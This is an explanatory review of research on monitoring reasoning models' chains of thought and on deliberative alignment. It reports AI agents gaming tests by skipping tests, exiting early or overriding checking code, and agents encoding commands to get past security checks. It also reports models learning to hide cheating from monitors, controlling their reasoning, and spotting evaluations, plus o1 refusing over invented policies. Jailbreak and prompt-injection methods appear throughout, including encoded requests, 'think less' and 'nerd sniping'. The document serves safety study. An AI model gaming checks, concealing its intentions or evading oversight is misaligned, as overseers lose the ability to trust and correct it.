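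Showing users the chain of thought creates a different pressure, because a company has to police whatever it shows them. A model asked for help with a dangerous chemical might go over the details before deciding to refuse. To display that reasoning, the company would have to train the model to keep it within usage policies, and the model might also learn to leave harmful intentions out of its reasoning.

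Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought from users mainly "to protect it from supervision pressure in the long term". A secondary reason was to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's outputs. Some scepticism is reasonable, because Pachocki wrote this two years after the release and the decision also protected a trade secret. But OpenAI did mention monitoring at the time. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes its explanation that hidden reasoning would let the company "read the mind" of the model, and that it might later want to check for signs that the model was manipulating the user.

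### Catching cheats during a training run

OpenAI published its main evidence in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o, with a simple prompt, to monitor a model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini during training. In each task, the model, OpenAI's most capable at the time, had to add functionality to a code repository so that all the tests passed. GPT-4o looked for signs that the model was subverting the tests.

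The agent discovered two hacks that worked in nearly every environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an exception that made the testing tool skip them. The researchers could find both afterwards with simple text searches, so they knew how many the monitor should have caught:

| What the monitor saw | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Overall | Precision |
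|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Giving the monitor the model's reasoning cut the share of missed hacks from 40% to 5%, with little change in precision. Precision here is the share of flagged attempts that contained one of the two hacks. It understates the monitor's accuracy because some of the other flags were for different kinds of cheating.

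The monitor detected the skipped tests before the researchers did, and they then fixed the bug that allowed the hack. It also found rarer cheats that worked only on particular problems. For example, the agent decompiled leftover files that contained the reference solution, and wrote its own version of pandas, a widely used data library, to override the functions that checked its work. Its reasoning was often blunt, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

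The 95% figure applies to two hacks obvious enough for a text search to find. Nobody knows how many subtler hacks went undetected, and the researchers' impression that there were few was anecdotal. GPT-4o's ability to monitor the agent is more encouraging, because GPT-4o is a much weaker programmer. Scalable oversight, the set of methods for supervising work that people cannot reliably judge unaided, needs weaker supervisors that can check stronger models.

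### Penalising the reasoning

An obvious next step after detecting bad reasoning is to penalise the model for it. Baker and colleagues tried this on a less capable model in the same kind of coding environment. They told the agent not to edit the tests but left it able to, and counted an attempt as cheating if the code passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. They showed the monitor only the chain of thought, to isolate the penalty's effect on it.

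The agent trained without a penalty for triggering the monitor cheated more and more as training went on, and described the cheating in its chain of thought. By halfway through training, the monitor caught almost every case. A second agent earned reward only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. It solved more problems honestly than the first agent and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In one example, the agent's reasoning discusses which function might be increasing a counter by mistake, but the agent then removes the test's check on that counter.

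GRPO's advantage calculation shows how a penalty can do this. A group of 8 attempts at a problem might contain 1 honest solution, 1 cheat hidden behind innocent-looking reasoning, 2 cheats disclosed in the reasoning, and 4 failures. Without the monitor, all four passing attempts get an advantage of +1.00. With it, the honest solution and the hidden cheat each get +1.73, while the disclosed cheats get −0.58, the same as the failures. Training then discourages disclosure and reinforces the hidden cheat as much as the honest solution.

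The penalty clearly helped early in training, but about a quarter of the way through, hidden cheating began to rise quickly. The researchers also tried leaving the first agent's training unchanged and using the monitor only to reject its finished solutions, with up to 32 tries per problem. This kept the rate of accepted cheats low around the point where the second agent's cheating began to climb, but by the middle of training the first agent often failed to produce anything the monitor would accept.

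A developer who could measure true cheating might stop the training before the model learned to hide it. Baker and colleagues could measure it only because they had built tasks where cheating was easy to detect. Their experiment shows that training can remove a model's habit of announcing its intentions, but it does not test whether training can hide reasoning that the model needs. The cheat was simple enough that a monitor that saw the edits would have caught it, while a more complicated cheat might require the agent to write out its plan.

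OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommends against applying strong optimisation pressure to the chain of thought and urges extreme caution even with light pressure. Without such pressure, the model may be slightly weaker or more expensive, a trade-off that Baker and colleagues call a monitorability tax. Their advice complicated an older view in AI safety that rewarding good reasoning steps is safer than rewarding results alone.

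Even developers who follow the advice can put some pressure on the reasoning. If they fix only the bugs that the monitor finds, later training may favour cheats that the monitor misses. A penalty for long reasoning could lead the model to leave some of its thinking out of the text. Baker and colleagues had seen no evidence of either problem, but they had not studied them systematically.

### The joint paper by rival developers

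In July 2025, advice that had come from one company gained wider support in a paper by Korbak and colleagues. Its co-authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, UK AISI and METR, writing as individuals. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed the paper.

The paper's main argument is that the worst harms, such as sabotaging a project or copying a model's own weights out of a company without anyone noticing, would probably take enough planning that the model would have to write some of it down. Written reasoning might also reveal bad goals before a model acts on them, or show that a test result is misleading because the model had memorised the answer or realised it was being tested.

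The authors asked developers to:

- develop good tests of monitorability;
- publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards;
- take the scores into account when deciding whether to train or release a model.

The last request could mean releasing an earlier version of a model if later training had made its reasoning harder to monitor. The paper made no recommendation on whether to show users the raw chain of thought. Showing it would let users report problems, but it would also put the company under more pressure to make the text look safe.

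The paper acknowledges that when a task does not require written reasoning, a clean transcript is weak evidence that a model is safe. More capable models may do more of their reasoning in activations, or realise that someone is monitoring them and disguise the text. The paper also warns against an unconditional rule against supervising the reasoning, because a developer might reasonably accept slightly worse monitoring in exchange for much better behaviour.

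### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI followed the first of these recommendations in December 2025 with a paper called *Monitoring Monitorability*. It introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, which fall into three types:

- **Intervention tests** work like the hint test: something in the prompt changes, and the monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether this affected the answer.
- **Process tests** use problems with only a few possible routes to a solution, such as a mathematics problem that requires a certain theorem. Experts list the routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
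- **Outcome-property tests** use a property that researchers can check independently, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and ask the monitor to predict it.

The main score, g-mean², is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. The true positive rate is the share of real cases the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases it does not flag. A monitor with rates of 0.90 and 0.95 scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because its true negative rate is 0, and one that flags nothing also scores 0. Flagging by coin toss gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

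A monitor with a high score can still be impractical when misconduct is rare. If 10 of 10,000 attempts involve cheating, the monitor that scores 0.855 will catch 9 of them and flag about 500 innocent attempts. That may be fine if the developer can easily have the model try again, but not if a person has to read every flagged attempt.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning did better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only its actions and outputs, and they generally did better still when the reasoning was longer. But they scored very low on a test of whether they could spot the model flattering the user. Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", also helped. Most of that benefit came from reading the model's reasoning about the question, because its answers to the user revealed less.

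OpenAI also found that monitorability rose early in two of its largest reinforcement learning runs and then changed little. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which tracks g-mean² in two other models, likewise describes better monitorability as a possible by-product of verifiable-reward training. These results are reassuring for those who worried that o1-style training would quickly make reasoning unreadable, but OpenAI warns that much larger runs could still do so.

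Model size also affects monitorability. OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining compute spanned a factor of 100, then compared them at equal capability. A small model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but it used more compute to answer, which is another form of the monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

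Chance had already produced one false alarm. During a reinforcement learning run, the score on a test for sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, appeared to drop. Guan and colleagues later found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the test was scoring the monitor on ordinary mistakes. The team had measured the effect of each prompt change as

*TE* = *p*₁ − *p*₀,

where *p*₁ is how often the behaviour occurred with the change and *p*₀ how often it occurred without it. It had kept every problem where this was above zero. When a change has no real effect, about half of the estimates will still be above zero by luck. The corrected method uses 60% of the samples to choose problems where the effect is clearly positive, and calculates the score from the other 40%. From about step 600 of the run, too few problems qualified for a reliable score.

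### How monitoring entered practice

Baker and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that monitoring the reasoning of released models had become standard practice at AI companies. They cited the o1 system card, which covers deceptive reasoning, and the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also covers manipulation, harmful intent and signs of distress in the model.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposed two simpler measures. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Any capable language model can be prompted to rate both. Several leading models scored well, but the researchers warn that these ratings describe a model's default behaviour and cannot replace tests on models that are trying to evade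 a monitor.

OpenAI has promised to report its scores in the system cards of new frontier reasoning models as long as monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. It also added scores to the cards for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and released most of its test data so that other developers could report their scores too.

The company also monitors the coding agents its own employees use. GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the full record of an agent's work, including its reasoning, for about 99.9% of this internal traffic, and people review the more serious cases within 30 minutes. According to IT Brief UK, the system covered tens of millions of these records in its first five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation reached the highest level. The monitor found agents encoding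 commands to get past security checks and trying to upload files to the public internet.

OpenAI noted that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently. This is weak evidence that the monitor is reliable, because an agent that hid its misconduct well might fool both the employees and the monitor. Similarly, the lack of top-level alerts could mean either that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed the worst cases.

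By October 2026, reading a model's chain of thought was part of a larger monitoring system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a sequence of layers: probes on the model's activations, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, further automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which is a better check than comparing it with employees' reports.

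### Objections to relying on it

Some critics doubt the measurements. Outside researchers using OpenAI's released tests found that, for three small DeepSeek models, only 3% to 24% of the questions in the hint tests passed the filter for a clear effect. Different questions passed for each model, which makes comparisons between models unreliable.

The researchers also found that some of the "impossible" coding tasks were possible. The tests set a length limit well below the length of a known solution, on the assumption that nobody could write a much shorter one. For one problem, the known solution had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid solution in 93, which the test would count as cheating. On the length-limited tasks, the monitor's score rose by about 17 points when the researchers counted only hacks for which the model gave no good reason. They argue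 that only outcome-property tests are directly relevant to misconduct, since the other two types mostly measure how well a model explains its work. This seems right, and it means that a good average over the whole suite is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

Another objection is that OpenAI uses its latest model to watch agents built on the same model. If that model started scheming, it might not report itself. An OpenAI researcher replied that older models also review the records, and that the misconduct seen so far mostly came from agents trying too hard to finish the task. This reply supports the current arrangement but gives little assurance about a future model with longer-term aims.

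Chain-of-thought monitoring may also add little where other defences work. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The computer scientist Chris Potts argued that chain-of-thought monitors would have given only "low-precision, redundant signals" compared with monitoring the infrastructure. His argument is most convincing for attacks that leave clear traces on a network, whereas a bug that an agent plants in thousands of lines of code might leave none.

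Other researchers question the rule against training the reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes models trained to be easier to monitor. On a set of short programming problems, the share of cases the monitor detected rose from 1.4% to 37.4%. On the flattery test, a measure of how much the reasoning revealed rose only from 15% to 19%, which is within the margin of error. The first gain suggests that some training on the reasoning can help, but the monitor still missed most cases, so it is a poor safeguard.

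The rule is hard to keep, and OpenAI has broken it by accident. Pachocki now says that the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers have made a similar complaint about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. Constantin also notes that Pachocki co-wrote the joint paper asking developers to disclose such changes.

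## Why written reasoning is becoming harder to rely on

Pachocki published that warning on 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the company's monitorability tests. When the monitor read only the chain of thought, Astra scored lower than Sol at most reasoning lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and its chain of thought was more often empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote at length.

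The exceptions were two sets of tests, one covering destructive actions and one in which a patient's opinion could sway the answer to a health question. Changing the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but even its long chains of thought gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the change. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as routine code cleanup, while Sol was more open about bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not regard this as proof of deliberate concealment.

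Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. Monitors that saw everything did worse with Astra at most lengths, and this result matters more because OpenAI's production monitors also see everything. In tests where models were instructed to evade monitoring, recent models succeeded more often than earlier ones, mainly on tasks that need little written reasoning.

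OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But a monitor also raises fewer flags when it misses more misconduct. For this reason, *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical review of the release, objects to several of OpenAI's alignment results, though not to those based on the model's behaviour.

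### Reasoning graded by accident

Baker and colleagues showed that penalising a chain of thought can teach a model to hide its cheating. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had accidentally put some of this pressure on their models. Some of the language models they used to score attempts during training received the reasoning as well as the answer. OpenAI listed GPT-5.4 Thinking, two small models, and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 as affected.

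OpenAI found the errors by building an automatic detector and running it over past training. It saw no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, examines the evidence. It also reports that Anthropic's error affected 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

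OpenAI had two main arguments. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards that graders gave, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. This makes a large effect unlikely, but a small one could still matter because commercial training runs are so big. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, affected graders scored 1.5% of attempts. Redwood Research thought OpenAI's comparison too coarse to notice if seeing the reasoning changed 1% of those scores. If the whole run contained 10 trillion tokens, which is the reviewer's guess, the number of tokens affected could be as high as

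10,000,000,000,000 × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 billion.

That may be more than in almost any published experiment on how quickly such pressure damages monitorability.

OpenAI had also run its own experiments, and all but one put more samples under pressure than the training of any affected model had. The reasoning in these experiments did not change in the ways the researchers measured, such as becoming more confident. Rare statements might respond differently. If a model mentioned wanting power in one affected attempt in a thousand and lost reward each time, it could learn to stop mentioning it without any change in its monitorability score. Redwood Research thought it about 3% likely that the training had suppressed such statements. OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the reviewer's added concern, but it would not convince a reader who suspected the company of reporting selectively, because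 some of its claims rest on data it did not share.

Google's case, from October 2026, shows clearer damage than OpenAI's. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run, separate from any production model, where the reward depended partly on the model's reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related words in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126 for example, the number of undisclosed hacks rose from about 11 to 46. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, so grading the reasoning probably caused the drop. This was only one small run, but Google measured undisclosed cheating directly,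 whereas OpenAI relied mostly on a general score.

OpenAI says it put no direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, but training could still have affected it indirectly. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, which could pass on a habit of leaving things out of their reasoning. Rewarding a model's answers can also change how it writes its reasoning. Redwood Research suspects that both effects may matter more than the small amount of accidental grading of reasoning, and warns that preventing such grading may not be enough to keep it monitorable.

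### Control over the text

A model could also hide its intentions by choosing what to write in its reasoning. CoT controllability, the ability to shape written reasoning when instructed to, is an indirect measure of whether a model could do this. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced CoT-Control, a test with over 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words.

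The 13 models tested followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Their reasoning often included statements that they were failing to comply, but they continued to fail. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised compliance only slightly. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at that point, but did not know why compliance was low or whether it would stay low.

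By September these rates had risen sharply. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. OpenAI compared the models at similar lengths because long reasoning is harder to control and Astra tends to write less. The rates rose on all three sets of questions and for all eight types of instruction.

In one example, GPT-5.5 and Astra were told to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters while solving a physics problem. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning discussing whether to follow the instruction, and then did not follow it. Astra alternated the letters from the start and got the answer right. In another example, Astra was told to think about anything except the trivia question in the prompt. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. This second example may show more about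 memory than about control, since a model can recall a fact without reasoning about it.

These tests measure obedience, and a model might control its reasoning better or worse when pursuing aims of its own. METR (2026) found that fine-tuning models on one set of instructions about reasoning raised their scores on CoT-Control by an average of 5.9%, but stressed that it had not shown any loss of monitorability. According to ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), UK AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, but struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

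At least one model may have more control over its reasoning than Astra. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still has more than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because CoT-Control did not yet exist. The low scores in March therefore applied to the models OpenAI had tested and were a poor guide to the whole industry.

### Problems solved without writing

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is of little use when the model can solve a problem without writing any. Researchers call this ability no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) capability, and measure it by how long the problems a model can solve take people. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 correctly answered about half the questions that take people roughly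 three minutes. This time horizon had doubled about every year since 2019 for frontier models.

On UK AISI's mathematics problems, Astra's horizon was about 40 minutes, measured in the time a strong competition student would need. No model tested earlier had exceeded about 6 minutes. The increase is about 2.7 doublings (log₂(40/6)). At Redwood Research's rate, that is nearly three years of progress in one release. The comparison is loose because Redwood Research's benchmarks covered far more than mathematics. When Astra came out, UK AISI also warned that it had had little time for testing and that its first estimate might be too high, because the model could have seen some of the problems in training.

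The ability seems to come largely from pretraining. Developers measure how well a pretrained model predicts text by its perplexity,

perplexity = exp(*L*),

where *L* is the loss, the average of −ln *p* over a text, and *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. Lower is better.

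In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI studied how stages of development affect chain-of-thought controllability and no-CoT capability, which is how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining could solve harder problems without written reasoning, and some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

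draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that perplexity and no-CoT capability are strongly correlated. There is a plausible reason for the link. To predict the next token of a mathematical text well, a model sometimes has to work out the next step within a single pass through its layers, and a model that can do this has less need to write the step down. If that is right, monitoring will get harder even for a developer that never grades a chain of thought, simply because pretraining keeps improving.

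### Recurrent depth

Korbak and colleagues argued that long calculations must appear in the text because a transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token. Recurrent depth relaxes this limit by passing the same token through some of the layers several times, so a model with this design, also called a looped transformer, can take more consecutive steps before it writes anything. Hashim (2026) writes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the design is commercially attractive because it gets better performance from a smaller, cheaper model.

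Two days before Astra's release, *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that the model used recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", but did not deny the report.

If GPT-4 could take 100 consecutive steps per token, to pick an arbitrary number, Astra could take at most 200. Writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning would let it make 1,000 more passes through its layers, each building on the text so far. Astra would therefore still have to write out any long calculation, so calling its reasoning neuralese would be an exaggeration. OpenAI also says that it used only a little recurrence and that the harm to monitorability was minimal.

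The objection about precedent is harder to answer. Hashim reports that some researchers want a firm norm against giving up any monitorability for performance, because a competitor that sees OpenAI benefit from a little recurrence may use more. The factor-of-two figure applies only to Astra, and later models could exceed it.

### Does reinforcement learning help or harm?

The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (February 2026) argues that it helps and studies whether the benefit extends beyond the training tasks. OpenAI's March paper on controllability also found a helpful effect: the controllability of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model fell by more than a factor of ten after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

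By November, however, Wang and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning could increase models' control over their reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that Astra's control grew during training and suggests that OpenAI may be teaching this skill by accident.

The length of the reasoning could explain part of the conflict. Verifiable-reward training first teaches a model to reason at length, as it did with R1-Zero, and long reasoning is both easier to monitor and harder to control. A model that already reasons well may gain more from being brief, and Astra writes less than Sol. Differences in the training tasks could also explain part of it. The OLMo run used only mathematics, but commercial training also rewards models for following detailed instructions in their answers, and that skill might carry over to their reasoning. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation directly.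 For now, results from short training runs on small models are weak evidence about what reinforcement learning does to a model like Astra.

### Whether capability alone explains the decline

Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed Astra's lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to architecture or direct pressure on the reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that capability explains much of the decline, but probably not all of it. According to the post, past trends implied that Astra would manage problems of about 5 to 9 minutes without written reasoning, far below UK AISI's estimate, and nobody was known to have predicted such a large fall in monitorability. Greater capability also doesn't obviously explain why controllability rose with more reinforcement learning, when the March paper had found the opposite. The post suggests that pretraining data may now include many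 descriptions of AI companies reading their models' reasoning, which could teach a model to expect its reasoning to be read.

OpenAI's later research partly supports the critics, since Wang and colleagues found that architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data had effects, as did perplexity. But they did not measure how much each contributed to Astra's decline, and if Astra had seen UK AISI's problems in training, less of that decline would be left to explain.

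OpenAI's choices can't be the only cause, because other companies' models show related changes. In May 2026, UK AISI predicted in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on 25 expert interviews, that oversight would erode. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported results from the institute's tests of models before release. Many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

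ifeng Tech reports that Google DeepMind acknowledged lower monitorability in Gemini 4 Argon than in earlier versions. In one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, which makes good behaviour in tests less informative. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse without intervention.

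Developers' options depend on the cause of the decline. If the cause is training data or architecture, they could correct it in the next model. If it is greater capability, they would have to accept weaker models, find a training method that offsets the decline, or rely on something other than the chain of thought.

### Proposed remedies

One proposal is to train for monitorability directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026) adds a stage after normal training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information,

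*I*(*C*; *A*) = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *C*),

the amount by which reading the chain of thought *C* reduces uncertainty about the output *A*. Suppose a model sabotages half of its programs. Whether a given program contains sabotage is then one bit of uncertainty. Reasoning that always reveals the sabotage removes the whole bit, and reasoning that reads the same either way removes none.

The method needs no monitor and no examples labelled good or bad, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular monitor. The researchers tried it on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less monitorable by compressing it, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models they had not altered in these ways, the training made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning. Even so, reasoning can predict what a model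 will do without revealing why. The method also puts training pressure on the chain of thought, which OpenAI tries to avoid.

Asking for clearer reasoning does not seem to work. Astra's reasoning revealed no more about its hacking than usual when the model was prompted to be more monitorable, though it revealed less when the model was prompted to be less monitorable.

Another approach is to design models that have to write down more of their reasoning. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes adaptive computation, in which the amount of internal processing varies and training moves as much of the reasoning as possible into the text. It argues that the alternative of training a small model extensively in reasoning is unlikely to succeed. The results are preliminary, and such a design would have to compete with looped models that save money by writing less.

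OpenAI's system card mentions two possible alternatives to reading a model's reasoning: confessions, in which the model reports separately on its own conduct, and monitors that read its activations. A confession could reveal a shortcut that needed no written reasoning, but only if the model is honest about it. OpenAI is also investigating whether it can reverse the rise in controllability. It promises not to accept further losses of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It plans to explain its approach later, but outsiders cannot hold it to that promise until it defines the limit.

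*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's suggestion that several companies each commit not to go beyond certain levels of pretraining loss, among other measures, until they reach a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply, but warned that loss has several drawbacks as a basis for limits. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so limiting it could slow the growth of no-CoT capability but could miss any control over its written reasoning that a model gains in later training.

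draganover asks every leading developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done. Outsiders could then see whether a new architecture lets a model do more unwritten reasoning than its perplexity would predict.

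## Teaching models to reason about safety rules

Developers can use a model's reasoning to improve its behaviour as well as to look for misconduct. Deliberative alignment trains a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. OpenAI introduced the method in *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) and reported using it to align its o-series models.

Earlier methods used written rules only to produce training labels. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model judges outputs against written principles, but the model in training is trained only on the resulting judgements and has to infer the principles from them. OpenAI argued that this was inefficient and left models uncertain about borderline cases. It also pointed out that ordinary chatbots had to answer immediately, without first reasoning through hard cases.

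### How the training works

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. They give it safety-related prompts, with the relevant rules in the system prompt. The model writes reasoning that refers to the rules, then an answer.
3. A judge model that also has the rules scores these examples, and developers discard the poor ones.
4. Developers delete the rules from the remaining examples and fine-tune the model to imitate the reasoning and the answers. The model has to learn the rules because it can no longer look them up.
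5. In reinforcement learning, the model answers more prompts and the judge scores the answers against the rules. The judge does not see the reasoning at this stage, because penalising a chain of thought can teach a model to hide things.

People write the rules but do not have to write or label answers. The method puts some pressure on the chain of thought, since the fine-tuning examples include reasoning the developers selected.

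OpenAI's example is a user who wants an untraceable way to take payments for a pornography website, "so the cops can't find me". The request is borderline because running such a site may be legal. If it were a training prompt, developers would add the rules on illicit behaviour to it. One draft might recommend a payment method because the site is legal, while another might refuse because the user wants to evade the police. The judge would keep only the second. Fine-tuning would then pair that draft with the request, without the added rules, and reinforcement learning would reward later answers that followed the same rules.

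In the published transcript, the user encoded the request by shifting each letter 13 places and told the finished o1 to answer in plain text without printing the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the request, considered whether the site was legal, recalled the rule against facilitating wrongdoing, and concluded that the user was trying to trick it. It then refused in one sentence.

### The first results

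OpenAI's system card for o1 compares it with GPT-4o. The scores are the share of responses that were acceptable:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful answers, standard set | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Avoiding harmful answers, harder set | 0.713 | 0.92 |
| Answering harmless requests that sound dangerous (XSTest) | 0.924 | 0.94 |
| Avoiding harmful answers, with images | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Answering harmless requests, with images | 0.48 | 0.96 |

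o1 also did much better on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It was unusual for a model to become safer on hard cases while also refusing fewer harmless requests. However, o1 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of deliberative alignment.

Reasoning about rules also created a new kind of mistake. OpenAI ran a monitor over about 100,000 responses from o1-preview and found that in 0.09% of them the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. In a similar case, o1 refused to write a study plan for a university application after reasoning that this would be academic "doping".

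### Whether more thinking makes models harder to jailbreak

If a model reasons about its rules, more time to reason might make it harder to fool. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), without training the models to resist the attacks. In one set of tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked block of text, which the attacker filled with examples in which the answer was always 42. Longer attacks worked better, but at any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model thought for longer. The same usually happened with prompt injection, in which the attacker hid instructions in a web page.

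Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of thinking time, without knowing which level they faced. They succeeded at every level, but needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest.

More reasoning helped much less when the rules were unclear. An attacking model could usually succeed within a few attempts by removing the bad intent from a request, for example by asking for an educational comparison of privacy tools. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grader, which counted such answers as failures even though they may not have broken OpenAI's policies. That explanation is fair, but it also means that more reasoning cannot settle whether a request is allowed when the rules are unclear.

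Zaremba and colleagues also found two weaknesses specific to reasoning models. A "think less" attack, which worked well on o1-mini, makes the model cut its reasoning short. "Nerd sniping" draws it into long, unproductive reasoning. At all but the lowest reasoning setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. More reasoning helps on average, but an unusually long chain of thought can indicate that an attack has succeeded.

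*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in 12 open models. Raising the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased QwQ-32B's resistance to prompt injection from about 35% to 75%. Resistance to plainly harmful requests barely changed, staying at around 70% for Qwen3-8B.

The result reversed when they counted harmful text in the reasoning as a failure, as it might be if an attacker could read it. If every token has at least a probability *p* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful token in a chain of *L* tokens is at least

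1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*.

With *p* = 0.0001, that probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In the prompt-injection test, one model's score fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. This matters most when the reasoning could reveal a password or dangerous instructions. A model that mentions an injected command while deciding to ignore it does no harm, unless it can use tools while reasoning and acts on the command.

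*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra thinking helps more when the attack resembles the model's training data. If so, extra thinking helps most in models that are already robust, and developers cannot substitute it for safety training.

### From refusing to safe completion

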